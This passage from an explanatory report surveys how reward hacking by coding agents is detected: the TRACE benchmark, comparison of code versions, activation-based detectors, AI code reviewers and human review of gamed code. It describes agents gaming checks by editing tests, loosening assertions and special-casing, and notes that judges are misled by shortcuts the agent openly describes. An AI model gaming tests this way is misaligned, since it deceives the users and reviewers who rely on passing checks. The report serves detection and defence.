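The judges in *EvilGenie* reviewed short programs in which the cheating was fairly obvious. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces a harder test called TRACE, a set of 517 coding sessions. The set includes 249 sessions with no reward hacking, and the rest cover 54 kinds of it, from loosened assertions to exploiting how tests are timed. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the sessions, with instructions to make the cheating subtle, and three software engineers checked them.

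GPT-5.2 was the best detector, with an F1 score of 45% when it judged sessions one at a time and 63% when it compared sessions in groups. F1 scores also take false alarms into account, although Deshpande and colleagues describe the second result as detecting 63% of the hacks. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms on single sessions but missed many hacks.

TRACE probably understates how well models detect the forms of gaming that matter most here. Some of its categories, such as padding code with comments, have little to do with passing tests. The models were best at identifying edited tests and special-casing, and worst at categories such as leaked information and tool misuse. However, they tended to treat a hack as legitimate if the user had accepted the work or the agent had openly described its shortcut. A judge that reads a pull request's description could make the same mistake.

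Comparing several versions of the same code might help ordinary teams too. If the shop asked for its shipping function five times, and four versions used a rate per kilogram while the fifth used a table of prices, the odd one would be easy to spot. Generating five versions would cost about five times as much, and the comparison would fail if they all contained the same shortcut.

To catch Version B, a judge would have to notice that the tests no longer match the pricing rule. The Qwen developers built a judge to compare tests with written tasks and measured it against human labels. Its F1 scores were between 75% and 81%, compared with 91% to 95% for judging whether the task itself was clear. The judge could run commands and read the code, so the lower scores suggest that matching tests to a request is hard even with that access.

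Model developers can also use a detector like Jiang and colleagues', which reads a model's internal activity as it writes code. When the detector also used some simple features of the finished files, it scored the shortcut higher than an honest attempt at the same problem about 99.7% of the time. But companies that sell access to models don't normally let customers see the internal activity it needs.

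### AI reviewers in place of a human reader

Most teams that use AI for review ask it to find ordinary bugs, and it has become much better at this. Yang and colleagues ran review agents on their benchmark of 1,000 bugs and counted a bug as found if one of the agent's top five comments identified it. The best agent, using Claude Opus 5, found 71.9%. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found 47.7%.

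Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had originally caught and 64.2% of those that people found only after the merge. The second figure is more relevant to replacing a human reader. A review took about ten minutes and cost about $3, so reviewing 44 pull requests a month would cost about $130 per developer.

The results are less encouraging for the kinds of changes an agent might game. Review agents did worse on large diffs and on pull requests that fix bugs. They were much better at finding bugs visible in the diff than bugs that required knowledge of the rest of the project. On private code from a large company, their scores were up to 25.5% lower. They also rarely ran the code (Claude Opus 5 did so in 9.7% of its turns), and some trusted misleading descriptions or comments.

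In the shop's case, an AI reviewer given the pricing rule would probably notice the missing rate in Version A. Without the rule, it would see only a small table of prices and three passing tests, as a human reviewer would. This is an inference, because Yang and colleagues tested ordinary bugs, not gamed code. They also didn't measure how many of the agents' other comments were wrong, although someone has to read all of those comments.

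Evidence so far suggests that many AI review comments aren't worth reading. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) compared pull requests from the AIDev dataset that had received comments but no formal approval or rejection. Projects merged 45.2% of the 281 reviewed only by AI tools and 68.4% of the 1,176 reviewed only by people. Among the 98 AI-reviewed pull requests that projects closed without merging, about 60% had mostly unimportant comments, though this classification relied largely on keywords.

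A lower merge rate doesn't show that the AI tools missed more defects. It could mean stricter review, and a pull request that no person commented on may be one that nobody wanted. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should assist people instead of replacing them, which is reasonable advice, but merge rates can't establish it.

An AI review doesn't necessarily improve the human review that follows. In a controlled experiment from *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, cited by Yang and colleagues, 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of small programs with planted faults. Those who started from a ChatGPT review found more minor problems than those who worked alone, but they didn't find more of the severe ones, save time or feel more confident.

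Models were much weaker in 2024, so the result on severe problems may no longer hold. The result on time is more likely to hold, because even developers who received a review that correctly listed every planted fault took as long as those without help. They had to check each comment against the code. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a study of an AI review tool in industry, also found that pull requests took longer to close after the tool was introduced, though developers may have spent that time fixing real problems.

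GitHub recommends requiring an AI review before human review. Teams can also tell the tool to flag specific changes, such as lowered coverage thresholds. Such a first pass seems the best use of AI reviewers for now, because they cost little and can read every test file thoroughly, no matter how many pull requests they have already reviewed.

### Human reviewers on gamed code

TRACE comes closest to testing whether people recognise gamed code when they read it. Deshpande and colleagues report that people did well at recognising both mechanical cheating, such as edited tests, and cheating that required understanding the task's purpose. The three engineers who checked the dataset rated the hacks moderately difficult to detect, at 2.5 on a scale of 1 to 5.

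But those engineers knew they were looking for reward hacking and had a list of its forms. Their judgments also decided which sessions stayed in the dataset, so cases they found confusing were more likely to drop out. A reviewer at the shop would have a diff, a green check and no warning, and may do much worse.

The easiest way for a reviewer to expose both faulty versions is to try an input that the tests don't cover. GitHub's ten-minute routine for reviewing agents' pull requests sets aside about three minutes to trace the most important change from input to output. For the shipping function, that is enough time to work out the price of a 5 kg parcel from the pricing rule and compare it with what the function returns. In a 1,500-line pull request, the reviewer would first have to identify the shipping function as the part to trace.
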